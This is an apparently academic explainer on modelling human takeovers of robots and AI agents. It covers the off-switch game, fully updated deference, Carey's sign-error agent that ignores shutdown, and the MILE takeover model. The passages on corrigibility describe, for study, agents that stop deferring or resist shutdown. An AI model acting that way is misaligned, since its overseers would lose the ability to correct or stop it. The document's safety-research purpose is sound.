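gain = σ² × (average slope of the overseer's permission curve) − |μ| × P(the overseer overrules the agent's best guess)

The permission curve is the probability that the overseer allows the action, plotted against U. The steeper the curve, the more strongly the decision depends on value, and the agent's uncertainty multiplies the benefit of that dependence. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overruling were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine what the agent does.

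In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted produced less value for the human, and the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. Making an agent as uncertain as possible so that it always asks can therefore make it less useful.

### Will the agent keep deferring?

The main objection is that an agent measures the gain from deferring by its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, that is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Here G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so Rob stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about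 1.2%.

One could reply that Rob is right to go ahead, since a "no" from Alice might be a mistake, and wrongly giving up the booking would be far worse for her on average than wrongly making it. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If overseers can err, designers have to get the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

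Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a related problem, which they call fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-created the off-switch game. An agent that learns by watching people could resist being switched off, learn everything it can about human preferences and then act on what it has learned, an option that the game leaves out. By then the agent would have nothing left to learn from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their paper. It would do little harm if the agent ended up with the right preferences, but an agent whose initial beliefs ruled those out would end up with the wrong ones and have no reason to defer.

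Russell replied that "keep observing" is an action that the agent can propose. The agent does better to ask unless it is certain how the human will respond. It could become certain of terrible preferences only if its designers had given the true ones a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle far from what humans value. They disagree mainly about whether an agent could be wrong about human preferences in a way that no evidence would correct.

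A programming error can have this effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an agent with a 10% chance of containing a sign error that would make it count a loss of 50 as a gain. The faulty agent ignores the order to shut down because it calculates that its action will produce a large gain. The harmful situation arises half the time, so there is a 5% chance of losing 50, which is an expected loss of 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in any other case, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

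A practical response is for the agent to test its model before trusting it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a simulated robot obeys too little when its model omits something the human cares about. They had the robot obey all of its first ten orders while testing whether its model could account for each one. If the model often failed, the robot kept obeying. This improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete. Carey objects that some faults would pass the test. For example, a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one will predict every order perfectly and may then choose the bad action every time.

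Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that shuts the agent down whatever the rest of the system computes. In the sign-error example, such an override raises the human's expected result to 0.9, if the agent can't avoid the situations where the button works. Safety drivers and robot operators normally have an override like this, so a model of their takeovers must include the game's fallible overseer but can omit its deferential agent.

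## A probit model that includes the overseer's forecast of the agent

In the off-switch game, the agent proposes an action and waits for the human's decision. A robot arm that chooses a new movement several times a second can't wait. Its overseer sees each movement only as it happens, so they have to decide whether to take control based on what they think the arm will do next. MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning) includes this forecast in the takeover rule.

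Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. An overseer will probably take over, even though the robot has not touched the jar and might stop in time. If the jar is plastic, they are less likely to do so. The decision depends on both what the overseer expects the robot to do and how bad the result would be.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had already modelled a similar decision in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), in which people watched a robot clear a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick the object up themselves, which scored 0. The robot scored 3 for moving a wine glass and −9 for breaking it, 2 for moving a can of fish and −4 for failing, and 1 for moving a bottle of water and 0 for failing. Someone who gives the robot a 70% chance of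 success should expect −0.6 from the glass, 0.2 from the can and 0.7 from the bottle, and so should step in only for the glass. The people in this study could see which object the robot was reaching for and had to guess only whether it would succeed, whereas the overseer in MILE also has to guess the action.

### The takeover rule

Let a_h be the action the overseer would take if they were in control, and let π̂ be their forecast of the agent, which gives a probability to each action a′ the agent might take. The takeover rule is

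P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

where the average E is over the forecast. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1. The first two terms form a value gap, but one based on what the overseer expects of the agent instead of what the agent does. The last term, c, is the effort of taking over, and does the same job as δ in the earlier value-gap rule. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, explains in its summary of MILE that this effort can be physical or cognitive.

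On the cart, the overseer would stay central, which is worth 9. Suppose c is 3.

| Overseer's forecast | Expected value | Value gap minus c | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay central | 9 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 90% central, 10% towards the wall | 8.3 | −2.3 | 0.01 |
| Certain to drift | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% central, 50% towards the wall | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Certain to head for the wall | 2 | 4 | More than 0.999 |

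The table does not include the cart's actual choice. If the overseer thinks the cart will stay central with 90% probability, they leave it alone about 99 times in 100, even when it then turns towards the wall. EIL would treat the lack of intervention as approval of the turn. If the forecast is 50%, the overseer takes control 69% of the time, even when the cart was going to stay central, and EIL would penalise a good action. The rule covers only one moment. Once the cart has turned, the overseer sees a new state and makes a new forecast.

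The jar example works the same way. For illustration, the robot has a 5% chance of hitting the jar, and a miss has a value of 9. If a broken glass jar has a value of −91, the expected value is 4 and the takeover probability is 0.98. If a knocked-over plastic jar has a value of 2, the expected value is 8.65 and the takeover probability is 0.004.

The overseer's own action is also uncertain, because MILE models the overseer as an expert who sometimes errs. The full rule therefore averages the formula over the actions the overseer might choose. In the cart example, this lowers the result for the even forecast only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66.

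### Replacing values with log-probabilities

The robot doesn't know Q, and MILE never estimates it. Instead, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the overseer picks actions by the exponential rule from the last section, with an error scale of 1. This is known as a Boltzmann policy:

π_h(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q) over all the actions, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln π_h(a | s) = Q(s, a) − ln Z(s). The second term is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when one action is compared with another:

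ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

| Cart's action | Q(s, a) | Probability that the overseer would choose it | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay central | 9 | 0.952 | −0.05 |
| Drift near the wall | 6 | 0.047 | −3.05 |
| Head for the wall | 2 | 0.0009 | −7.05 |

In both columns, staying central is 3 higher than drifting and 7 higher than heading for the wall. The takeover rule can therefore use log-probabilities throughout, and anyone who has the overseer's policy and forecast can calculate the chance of a takeover without knowing any of the values.

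The substitution also gives c a concrete meaning. If c = 3 and the overseer forecasts a single action with certainty, they are more likely than not to take over when their own action is more than e³ (about 20) times as probable under their policy as the forecast action.

A policy shows how actions compare within a state, but not how good the state is overall. For example, adding 100 to all three values on the cart leaves the probabilities unchanged. MILE's overseer doesn't need to know the overall level of value, because the rule uses only the value gap.

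This depends on the exponential rule. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern, the log-probabilities no longer equal the value differences, although MILE can still fit them to the logged data.

### Training the policy and the forecast together

MILE has two neural networks. The policy π_θ represents the overseer's policy during training and controls the robot afterwards. The forecast π̂_ξ is useful only for explaining takeovers and is discarded when training ends. Every step of the takeover formula is differentiable, so a single log entry can adjust both networks.

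When there are only a few possible actions, MILE treats "no takeover" as one more option and minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(predicted probability of what the overseer did). The predicted probability of taking over and choosing action a is π_θ(a | s) × P(takeover | s). In the cart example with the even forecast, taking over and steering to the centre has probability 0.63 and gives a loss of 0.47, while no takeover has probability 0.34 and gives a loss of 1.07.

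(Multiplying the two probabilities is a shortcut. By the model's own logic, an overseer who would only have drifted has little reason to take over, so drifting should be rarer after a takeover than in the overseer's policy generally. The shortcut gives a takeover followed by drifting a probability of 0.03, where the exact calculation gives 0.0003.)

Robot arms have continuous movements, so MILE uses two losses for them. Let ν be 1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise, and let ν̂ be the predicted probability of a takeover:

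J₁ = −average of [ν log ν̂ + (1 − ν) log(1 − ν̂)], over all steps

J₂ = −average of log π_θ(a_h | s), over the steps where the overseer had control

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5

J₁ covers when the overseer steps in and updates both networks, while J₂ covers what the overseer does next and updates only the policy. If λ were 0, only J₂ would remain, and the method would only copy the overseer's corrections, as HG-DAgger does.

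The robot learns from the overseer's silence through J₁. Suppose the model predicts a takeover with probability 0.66 and the overseer does not take over. Training can reduce the loss by shifting the forecast towards staying central, since a 90% forecast of staying central lowers the predicted probability to 0.01. It can also weaken the policy's preference for the centre over the wall, and reducing that preference from 7 to 5 lowers the probability to 0.29. The silence is consistent with either change, and equally with a larger c. Distinguishing between these explanations requires other evidence, mainly the overseer's corrections, which constrain the policy through J₂.

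The losses J₁ and J₂ don't include the agent's actual movements, so they don't force the forecast to resemble what the agent does. The forecast's starting point therefore matters. For the real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık first trained the forecast on the same three runs of the agent that they showed to the overseer.

### Simulations and a real peg

Korkmaz and Bıyık used four simulated tasks. One was a lunar lander with a short list of actions, and in the other three a robot arm had to open a drawer, press a button or insert a peg. The simulated overseer was an expert policy that took over according to MILE's formula. Its forecast of the agent came from a network trained on 100 runs to imitate the starting agent. They tuned c to keep takeovers below 30%, and trained the competing methods until each had as many takeovers in its data as MILE did.

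After one round of training, MILE had the best or joint-best result in every task. It tied with HG-DAgger and two methods based on weighted copying in the lunar lander, and with RLIF, the reinforcement learning method of Luo and colleagues, in peg insertion. MILE also beat a plain neural network that learned to predict the takeovers without the formula, so the formula contributed something beyond the data. But the formula had also generated the data, so, as with EIL, the simulations cannot show whether people behave this way.

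In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, with 20 rounds of one episode each, MILE matched the expert's success rate within ten rounds and then passed it, while most of the other methods fell short. On their project page, Korkmaz and Bıyık instead describe this benchmark as the success rate of the starting policy with the expert stepping in. They also gave the competing methods up to five full demonstrations of the drawer task. The copying methods then caught up with MILE, which had no demonstrations, but levelled off near the expert's success rate.

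In the real-world task, a robot arm had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole in a wooden box, with very little clearance. The arm used camera images and the position of its gripper. Its initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. A person watched and could take over at any time with a game controller. Each round added three runs with takeovers, and after four rounds, or 12 runs, the arm succeeded 80% of the time. The other imitation methods barely improved.

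Korkmaz and Bıyık then had ten people supervise the same task to test how well the model predicted takeovers. In one experiment, each person supervised five runs before the robot retrained. In the other, each person supervised five rounds of two runs, and the robot retrained after each round. MILE predicted the takeovers better than two alternatives. One always predicted that the person would not step in, which is right 60–70% of the time when people take over at 30–40% of steps. The other was a neural network trained on the takeovers from earlier rounds.

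Neither baseline is hard to beat. The network had only a few runs to learn from, and with so little data, a formula with the right general shape will beat a flexible network even if some of its details are wrong. A more informative baseline would have been a version of MILE that kept the value comparison but used the agent's real action in place of the forecast, since that would have tested whether the forecast matters. Most participants also rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. Korkmaz and Bıyık take this as a sign that the model mirrors real takeovers, but people can be satisfied with a robot's progress regardless of which model produced it.

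### Setting the effort cost by hand

The simple formula lacks the error scale needed for the experiments, so Korkmaz and Bıyık divided the value gap minus c by a scale σ. They chose c and σ by hand for each task. The last column below, calculated from c and σ, is the takeover probability when the forecast action is exactly as good as the overseer's own.

| Task | c | σ | Takeover probability with no value gap |
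|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Button | 150 | 200 | 0.23 |
| Drawer | 60 | 75 | 0.21 |
| Simulated peg | 75 | 175 | 0.33 |
| Real peg | 70 | 100 | 0.24 |

The value of c is about fifty times as large for pressing a simulated button as for landing a spacecraft because log-probabilities have a different scale in each policy, and surely not because the button task is that much more trouble to interrupt. Log-probabilities become very large when movements are continuous. For instance, if a policy is a bell curve over four dimensions of movement, an action six standard deviations from the centre in each dimension has a log-probability 72 below the peak, which is about the size of c for the real peg.

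The last column is also odd if taken literally. In every task except the lunar lander, an overseer who expects the agent to match their own performance exactly still takes over at between a fifth and a third of all steps, despite the effort. In these tasks, c and σ seem to serve mostly to match the overall rate of takeovers, and the value of c is a poor measure of how hard the controls are to use.

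An engineer could learn c from data instead. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested a variant of MILE that learns c, using 876 corrections from the 120 people who supervised the shape-fitting robot arm. A model trained on comparisons between moments before the correction, and between the corrected and planned paths, was significantly better than the variant at inferring a person's goal and predicting how soon they would step in. The variant's goal inference also got worse for people who were not in its training data.

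This is only limited evidence against MILE. The variant replaced the two policies with two value functions and valued the forecast with the one that represented the robot, whereas the original applies the overseer's values to both sides of the comparison. The test also concerned goals and timing, while MILE is meant to train a policy.

### Memory and mistaken forecasts

One of the two limits Korkmaz and Bıyık name is that the model's takeover probability depends only on the current state. They point out that a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before stepping in. On the cart, an overseer might forgive one drift and lose patience at the fourth, but the formula gives the same probability each time. They partly addressed this by including the previous three steps in the state, but at ten decisions a second those steps cover less than half a second, which is probably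 too short for an overseer to lose patience. Teegavarapu and colleagues find that real takeovers tend to follow a longer stretch of stalled progress.

The other limit is the assumption that the overseer forecasts the agent accurately. The formula allows a mistaken forecast, since π̂ can be any set of probabilities, but the experiments gave overseers good forecasts. The simulated overseer's forecast came from the agent's own behaviour, and the human participants watched three runs before they began.

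People often know less about the robot than this forecast assumes. Chen and colleagues found that inexperienced participants stopped their robot from moving the wine glass even though it was fully capable of doing so. The participants' forecasts also changed as they watched. When the robot cleared the water bottles first, people came to trust it and interfered less when it moved the glass. In a version where the robot was likely to fail, it sometimes dropped bottles on purpose so that people would step in before it reached the glass. A forecast that starts from three runs and changes only when the robot retrains would not reflect these changes within a session.

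A worse problem is that low expectations do not always lead to more takeovers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its trials if left alone. They expected people to distrust the poor robot and correct it needlessly, and to trust the good one for too long. They found the reverse:

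| Robot | Failures that people did not correct | Successes that people corrected anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 25% of trials | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Succeeds in 75% of trials | 2.8% | 9.8% |

Their explanation is that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. To capture this in MILE, c would have to rise as the forecast gets worse, but the model keeps it constant. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the contrast with the wine glass. People at the table had to decide as the robot started moving, but people beside the arm could wait, and with the poor robot they typically waited until it had completed about 95% of its path.

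An engineer can also give the overseer a forecast instead of guessing what the overseer predicts. The system in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) draws the agent's predicted path on a screen, and the overseer takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road. Training then raises the log-probability of the overseer's action relative to the agent's, both in the current state and in the first few predicted states. The prediction assumes that the agent will repeat its current action, so a cart that is about to straighten out would still appear to be heading for the wall.

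## What takeover data can and cannot reveal about values

An overseer who leaves the cart alone may be content with it, optimistic about its next move, or reluctant to reach for the joystick. The log looks the same in all three cases, and a longer log might not help. Econometricians call this an *identification* problem. If different overseers would produce exactly the same data, however much was collected, no estimation method can use that data to tell them apart.

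Such ambiguity is often harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions produce identical demonstrations or comparisons, and point out that the ambiguity matters only if those functions lead to different results in use. An engineer who only wants to predict takeovers can therefore accept more ambiguity than one who wants the cart to choose well by itself.

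### Different values behind one log

Under the basic rule, the overseer takes over when Q(s, a) < τ. Let f be any strictly increasing function. Then Q < τ exactly when f(Q) < f(τ), so an overseer with values f(Q) and tolerance f(τ) takes over at the same moments.

| Overseer | Stay central | Drift near the wall | Head for the wall | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 41 | −3 | 40 |
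| C | 6 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

All three overseers take over only when the cart heads for the wall, even though Overseer C prefers drifting to staying central. The order of the values can change without affecting takeovers, as long as each value stays on its own side of the tolerance. The data therefore show which side each value falls on, but not how the values on that side rank. Spencer and colleagues accept this limit, and describe EIL as learning a level set of the value function (in effect, the boundary of the good-enough region) rather than the whole function.

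Overseers A and B rank the actions identically but disagree about risk. Suppose a manoeuvre is equally likely to leave the cart in the centre or heading for the wall. Its average value is 5.5 for A, who would rather let the cart drift, and 43.5 for B, who would rather take the chance. Neither overseer takes over, so an agent trained on the log has no basis for choosing between the manoeuvre and drifting.

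Other odds would distinguish A from B. If the manoeuvre has only a 40% chance of ending in the centre, it is worth 4.8 to A, who tolerates it, and 34.2 to B, who takes over. In general, an overseer's decisions about a set of gambles with known odds reveal how far each outcome lies from the tolerance relative to the others. This is an old result in decision theory, where preferences over gambles determine a person's utilities except for the zero point and the unit. It holds only if the overseer knows the odds and judges each gamble by the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their odds.

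Another difficulty is that a reward learned from averages can be wrong when conditions change. Drifting might be worth 6 on average because the cart scrapes the wall half the time, for a value of 2, and stays clear the other half, for a value of 10. Or it might be worth 6 whether or not the cart scrapes the wall. Takeovers that depend only on the average are the same in both cases. If worn tyres then make the cart scrape the wall nine times in ten, the value of drifting falls to 2.8 in the first case, which is below tolerance, and stays at 6 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any data that depend on rewards only through action values. Wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, the reward learned from such data can be essentially arbitrary.

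### A strict overseer or a bad place?

The tolerance may also vary from state to state, in which case the overseer takes over when Q(s, a) < τ(s). Adding any number k(s) to both sides does not change when the overseer takes over, so the data cannot separate the overseer's strictness in a state from the value of being there. An overseer who always takes over when the cart drifts near a certain doorway may value drifting there at only 3, or may value it at the usual 6 but have a tolerance of 7 there because their manager's office is behind the door.

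On the level crossing, where stopping is dangerous, the overseer's tolerance might be −20. They value creeping across at −5, so they let the cart do it. An engineer who assumes a tolerance of 4 everywhere will conclude that the overseer values creeping across at 4 or more.

This error doesn't affect which action the cart chooses on the crossing, because k(s) shifts the values of all actions there equally. It does harm when the cart uses the value of a later state to evaluate the step that leads there. The cart may then choose the route over the crossing because the overseer never intervened there.

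### Unit, zero point and forecast

In a probit model, the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = Φ((τ − Q(s, a)) / σ)

where σ is the size of the overseer's errors. Only the whole fraction affects the data. If one multiplies Q, τ and σ by the same positive number and then adds a constant to Q and τ, the fraction stays the same. For example, values of 9, 6 and 2 with τ = 4 and σ = 2 give takeover probabilities of 0.006, 0.16 and 0.84. Values of 50, 20 and −20 with τ = 0 and σ = 20 give the same ones. An overseer with strong preferences and an unsteady hand thus looks exactly like one with mild preferences and a steady hand.

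The same limits hold for any model in which people pick the option with the highest utility, as the textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* explains. Econometricians therefore set one option's coefficients to zero and fix the scale by convention. MILE likewise sets the error scale of the overseer's action choices to 1.

MILE's forecast of the agent adds a further ambiguity, because the forecast and the effort cost c enter the formula in the same place. Suppose two overseers would both stay central, which is worth 9:

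| Overseer | Forecast | Value gap | c | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50% central, 50% towards the wall | 3.5 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Optimistic | 90% central, 10% towards the wall | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.31 |

The reluctant overseer needs easier controls and the optimistic one needs better information about the cart, but their logs at this spot are identical. To tell them apart, an engineer could display the cart's planned path, so that both have the same forecast, or observe them in a wide empty hall where everything the cart might do is equally good. In the hall, the value gap is zero whatever the forecast, so only c affects how often each overseer takes over. The reluctant overseer would almost never take over, while the optimistic one would do so at about 12% of steps. The hall test works only if the engineer already knows that the overseer regards all the actions there as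 equally good.

### Why mistakes are informative

An overseer who never errs reveals less than one who errs in a regular way. With logistic errors and b = 1, overseer A takes over in 0.7% of cases when the cart stays central, 12% when it drifts and 88% when it heads for the wall. The logarithm of the odds recovers the distance from the tolerance:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (τ − Q(s, a)) / b

The results are −5, −2 and 2. Overseer B's distances are −50, −1 and 43, and no value of b gives those results when the distances are divided by it, so the frequencies rule out B, although the exact threshold could not. Only the unit and the zero point remain undetermined.

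Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern in comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Error-free answers show only which piece is better, while answers with exponential (Boltzmann) errors also show by how much. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that this advantage of noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily large. In some decision problems, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward, while the behaviour of a person with Boltzmann errors reveals it completely. Similarly, if all the candidate values for an action are above the tolerance, a takeover log can help distinguish them only if the overseer is noisy, because an error-free overseer would never take over.

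Chan and colleagues also simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour in small random environments. With enough data and the correct model of the person, all but one kind allowed better inference at some setting than perfect rationality did. Short-sightedness helped in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their driving revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, which revealed about half of what there was to learn.

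The catch is that the engineer has to know what the errors look like. Suppose the log shows takeover rates of 0.7% for staying central and 12% for drifting. The inferred distances above the tolerance, each in its own curve's unit, depend heavily on the assumed curve:

| Assumed error curve | Stay central | Drift near the wall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (probit) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Logistic | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
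| Cauchy (very long tails) | 48 | 2.5 | 19 |

If the curve can have any shape, one can change the distances in any way that preserves their order and adjust the curve to compensate. The takeover frequencies then determine only the ranking of the distances. If the size of the error can also differ between situations, the frequencies don't determine even the ranking. A takeover rate of 12% fits a value of 6 with b = 1, but it also fits a value of 9 with b = 2.5, where the larger b might describe an overseer whose attention wanders whenever the cart drifts.

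Chan and colleagues found that treating systematically biased people as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour altogether. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, and the noise model rates the two rewards as about equally good. Similarly, an overseer who looks only one second ahead would not take over while the cart heads for a wall two seconds away, and this would look like indifference to crashes under a model with the wrong kind of error. In many cases, though, modelling the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, was still much better than assuming noise.

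### Finding the line without an error curve

An engineer who doesn't trust any particular curve can assume only that the overseer is more likely than not to take over exactly when the value is below the tolerance. The errors can otherwise have any distribution, which can differ between situations. The economist Charles Manski developed a method for this in 1975, the *maximum score estimator*.

The method looks for the dividing line that best fits the log. A line scores +½ for each predicted takeover that happened and −½ for each that did not. Suppose the cart performs each of its three actions fifty times, and the overseer takes over 0 times when it stays central, 6 times when it drifts and 44 times when it heads for the wall. A line that predicts takeovers only for the wall scores 22 − 3 = 19. Predicting them for drifting as well adds 3 and subtracts 22, which brings the total to 0. The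 best line therefore predicts takeovers only when the cart heads for the wall.

Estimation under weak assumptions takes more data and computation. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, explain that the estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most standard estimators. The computation is also very hard because the score changes in jumps. EIL avoids this difficulty by using a hinge loss. Horowitz and Lee note that under certain conditions the hinge loss still classifies the observed situations correctly, but this does not settle how to classify new ones.

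A small example shows why new situations are a problem. Suppose a takeover is more likely than not when v − wd > 0, where v is the cart's speed towards the wall in metres per second, d is its distance from the wall in metres, and w is the unknown weight on distance, relative to a weight of 1 on speed. The log contains only two situations, both one metre from the wall. At 1 m/s the overseer usually stays out, so w is at least 1. At 2 m/s they usually take over, so w is at most 2. More data from these two situations cannot narrow that range.

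| New situation | Possible values of v − wd | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s, one metre away | 1 to 2 | Takeover |
| 1 m/s, two metres away | −3 to −1 | No takeover |
| 3 m/s, two metres away | −1 to 1 | Undetermined |

Horowitz and Lee compute each end of such a range with a linear program, which is much faster than finding the best score. When the range includes zero, they leave the case unclassified, for example until more information arrives. A cart could then slow down or ask the overseer.

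### An overseer who wants the opposite

So far we have assumed that the overseer takes over whenever value is too low. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without even that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

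On the cart, the following overseers all take over only when the cart heads for the wall:

- one who values the actions at 9, 6 and 2 and takes over when the value is below 4
- one who values them at −9, −6 and −2 and takes over when the value is above −4
- one who doesn't care about the cart at all and grabs the joystick near walls out of habit

Observing these overseers in more situations won't distinguish them, because they can all behave identically in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because reversing both the values and the planner barely lengthens the description, and the overseer with no values may be simpler to describe than the realistic one. Inferring values also requires an assumption about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call a *normative assumption*. In a threshold model, this assumption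 is the takeover rule.

One objection is that the same argument would imply that physicists can't separate laws from initial conditions, since a "law" that simply lists everything that happens would also explain the universe. Yet physicists do separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture, and their reasons for it are mostly informal. The reversed overseer doesn't depend on this conjecture. Which overseer is real doesn't matter for predicting takeovers, but it does matter if a cart acts on the inferred values, because the reversed values will make it steer into walls.

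In practice, a few modest assumptions can narrow the possibilities considerably. Assuming that people mostly act in their own interest could rule out the reversed overseer. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and add either that the person is close to optimal or that the reward is known for some of the tasks. When some rewards are known, one can first learn how the person plans from those tasks, then use this to infer the unknown rewards.

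Learning the biases gave better results than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed this improvement. A takeover rule is much simpler than a general planner, so it should be easier to learn. For example, an engineer could have overseers supervise a simulated cart with a published scoring system, fit their tolerance and errors there, and use the fitted values for the real cart. This only works if overseers supervise the real cart the same way they supervise the simulated one.

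Assuming that the overseer is reasonable doesn't help us tell whether they dislike drifting or mistakenly believe that the cart turns sluggishly, since a reasonable person could do either.

### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

A known price for takeovers supplies the missing unit for values. Suppose the engineer charges the overseer a fee x for each takeover and measures values in the same currency. The overseer then takes over when Q(s, a) < τ − x. Overseer A stops taking over at the wall once the fee exceeds 2, while B continues until it exceeds 43. If the engineer instead pays for takeovers, A begins to take over from a drifting cart when the payment exceeds 2 and from a central one when it exceeds 5. In each case, the amount at which the overseer switches is the distance between Q(s, a) and the tolerance τ.

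If the overseer makes errors, the engineer looks for the fee at which the overseer takes over half the time. Varying the fee also traces out the whole error curve, so the engineer doesn't have to assume its shape. Econometricians call a variable with this role a *special regressor*. It must have a known effect, vary independently of the errors and cover a wide enough range, since fees of less than 1 would never change A's decision. Nobody is likely to fine a safety driver for taking over, so this method is probably best used in a simulator.

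Changing the overseer's tolerance by an unknown amount is less useful than changing it by a known amount, but easier to arrange. If an overseer told to be strict takes over from a drifting cart but not from a central one, the overseer must value staying central more than drifting. Each level of strictness separates the behaviours the overseer tolerates from those that trigger a takeover, so testing enough levels produces a ranking.

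Repeated visits to the same state are most useful for estimating an action's value when that value is near the tolerance. With logistic errors, six takeovers in fifty passes imply that the value of drifting is roughly 1 to 3 units of b above the tolerance. Actions 5 and 20 units above it would both most likely produce no takeovers in fifty passes, so telling them apart takes many more visits.

*The corrective action* rules out overseer C if the overseer steers to the centre after taking over. If the overseer chooses corrections with Boltzmann errors, the frequencies of different corrections also reveal how much the actions differ in value within a state, but, as in MILE, they don't reveal the overall level of value. Corrections therefore have the same frequencies at a cluttered spot where the three actions are worth 2, −1 and −5 as at the usual spot.

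Takeovers supply the missing level if the tolerance is the same in both places, because even a central cart is below 4 at the cluttered spot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces ambiguity if each can distinguish rewards that the other cannot. They add that most of the sources they studied share similar gaps, and that data from several environments may help more. Corrections are scarce where the cart drives well, since the overseer has no reason to take over.

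*Direct comparisons* fill that gap. An engineer can show the overseer recordings of the cart staying central and drifting, and ask which is better. Comparisons between places also separate strictness from value. If an overseer considers drifting equally good by the doorway and elsewhere, but takes over only by the doorway, they must be stricter there.

Skalse and colleagues show that, in theory, a person's comparisons can determine the reward for every step that can occur, if the person compares all possible pieces of behaviour, including single steps, and makes Boltzmann errors of a known size. This requires unlimited answers, and people's errors are unlikely to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

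## Do people judge single actions or recent progress?

The basic rule and MILE's formula don't account for an overseer who gradually loses patience. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm and concluded that overseers respond to recent progress rather than the current action.

### Eight people and a simulated arm

All the participants had operated robots remotely before. Each supervised the arm as it learned three pick-and-place or assembly tasks, watching it through two camera views, and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of those steps.

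To measure value, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference agent on each task, with a reward only for success. The reference agent supplied the action value Q(s, a) and also V(s), the value of being in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. They then compared takeovers with other moments in two ways:

- relative value of the arm's action: Q(s, a) / Q(s, a\*), where a\* is the reference agent's action
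- progress over the last k steps: V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k})

The relative value of the arm's action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times, but progress was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task.

### The progress-aware rule

The takeover rule based on this finding has the same shape as flat error, with progress in place of the value gap:

P(takeover) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ; β otherwise

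Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted one k and one δ for all tasks and participants. The best fit was k = 9, about a tenth of an average attempt, and δ = −0.158.

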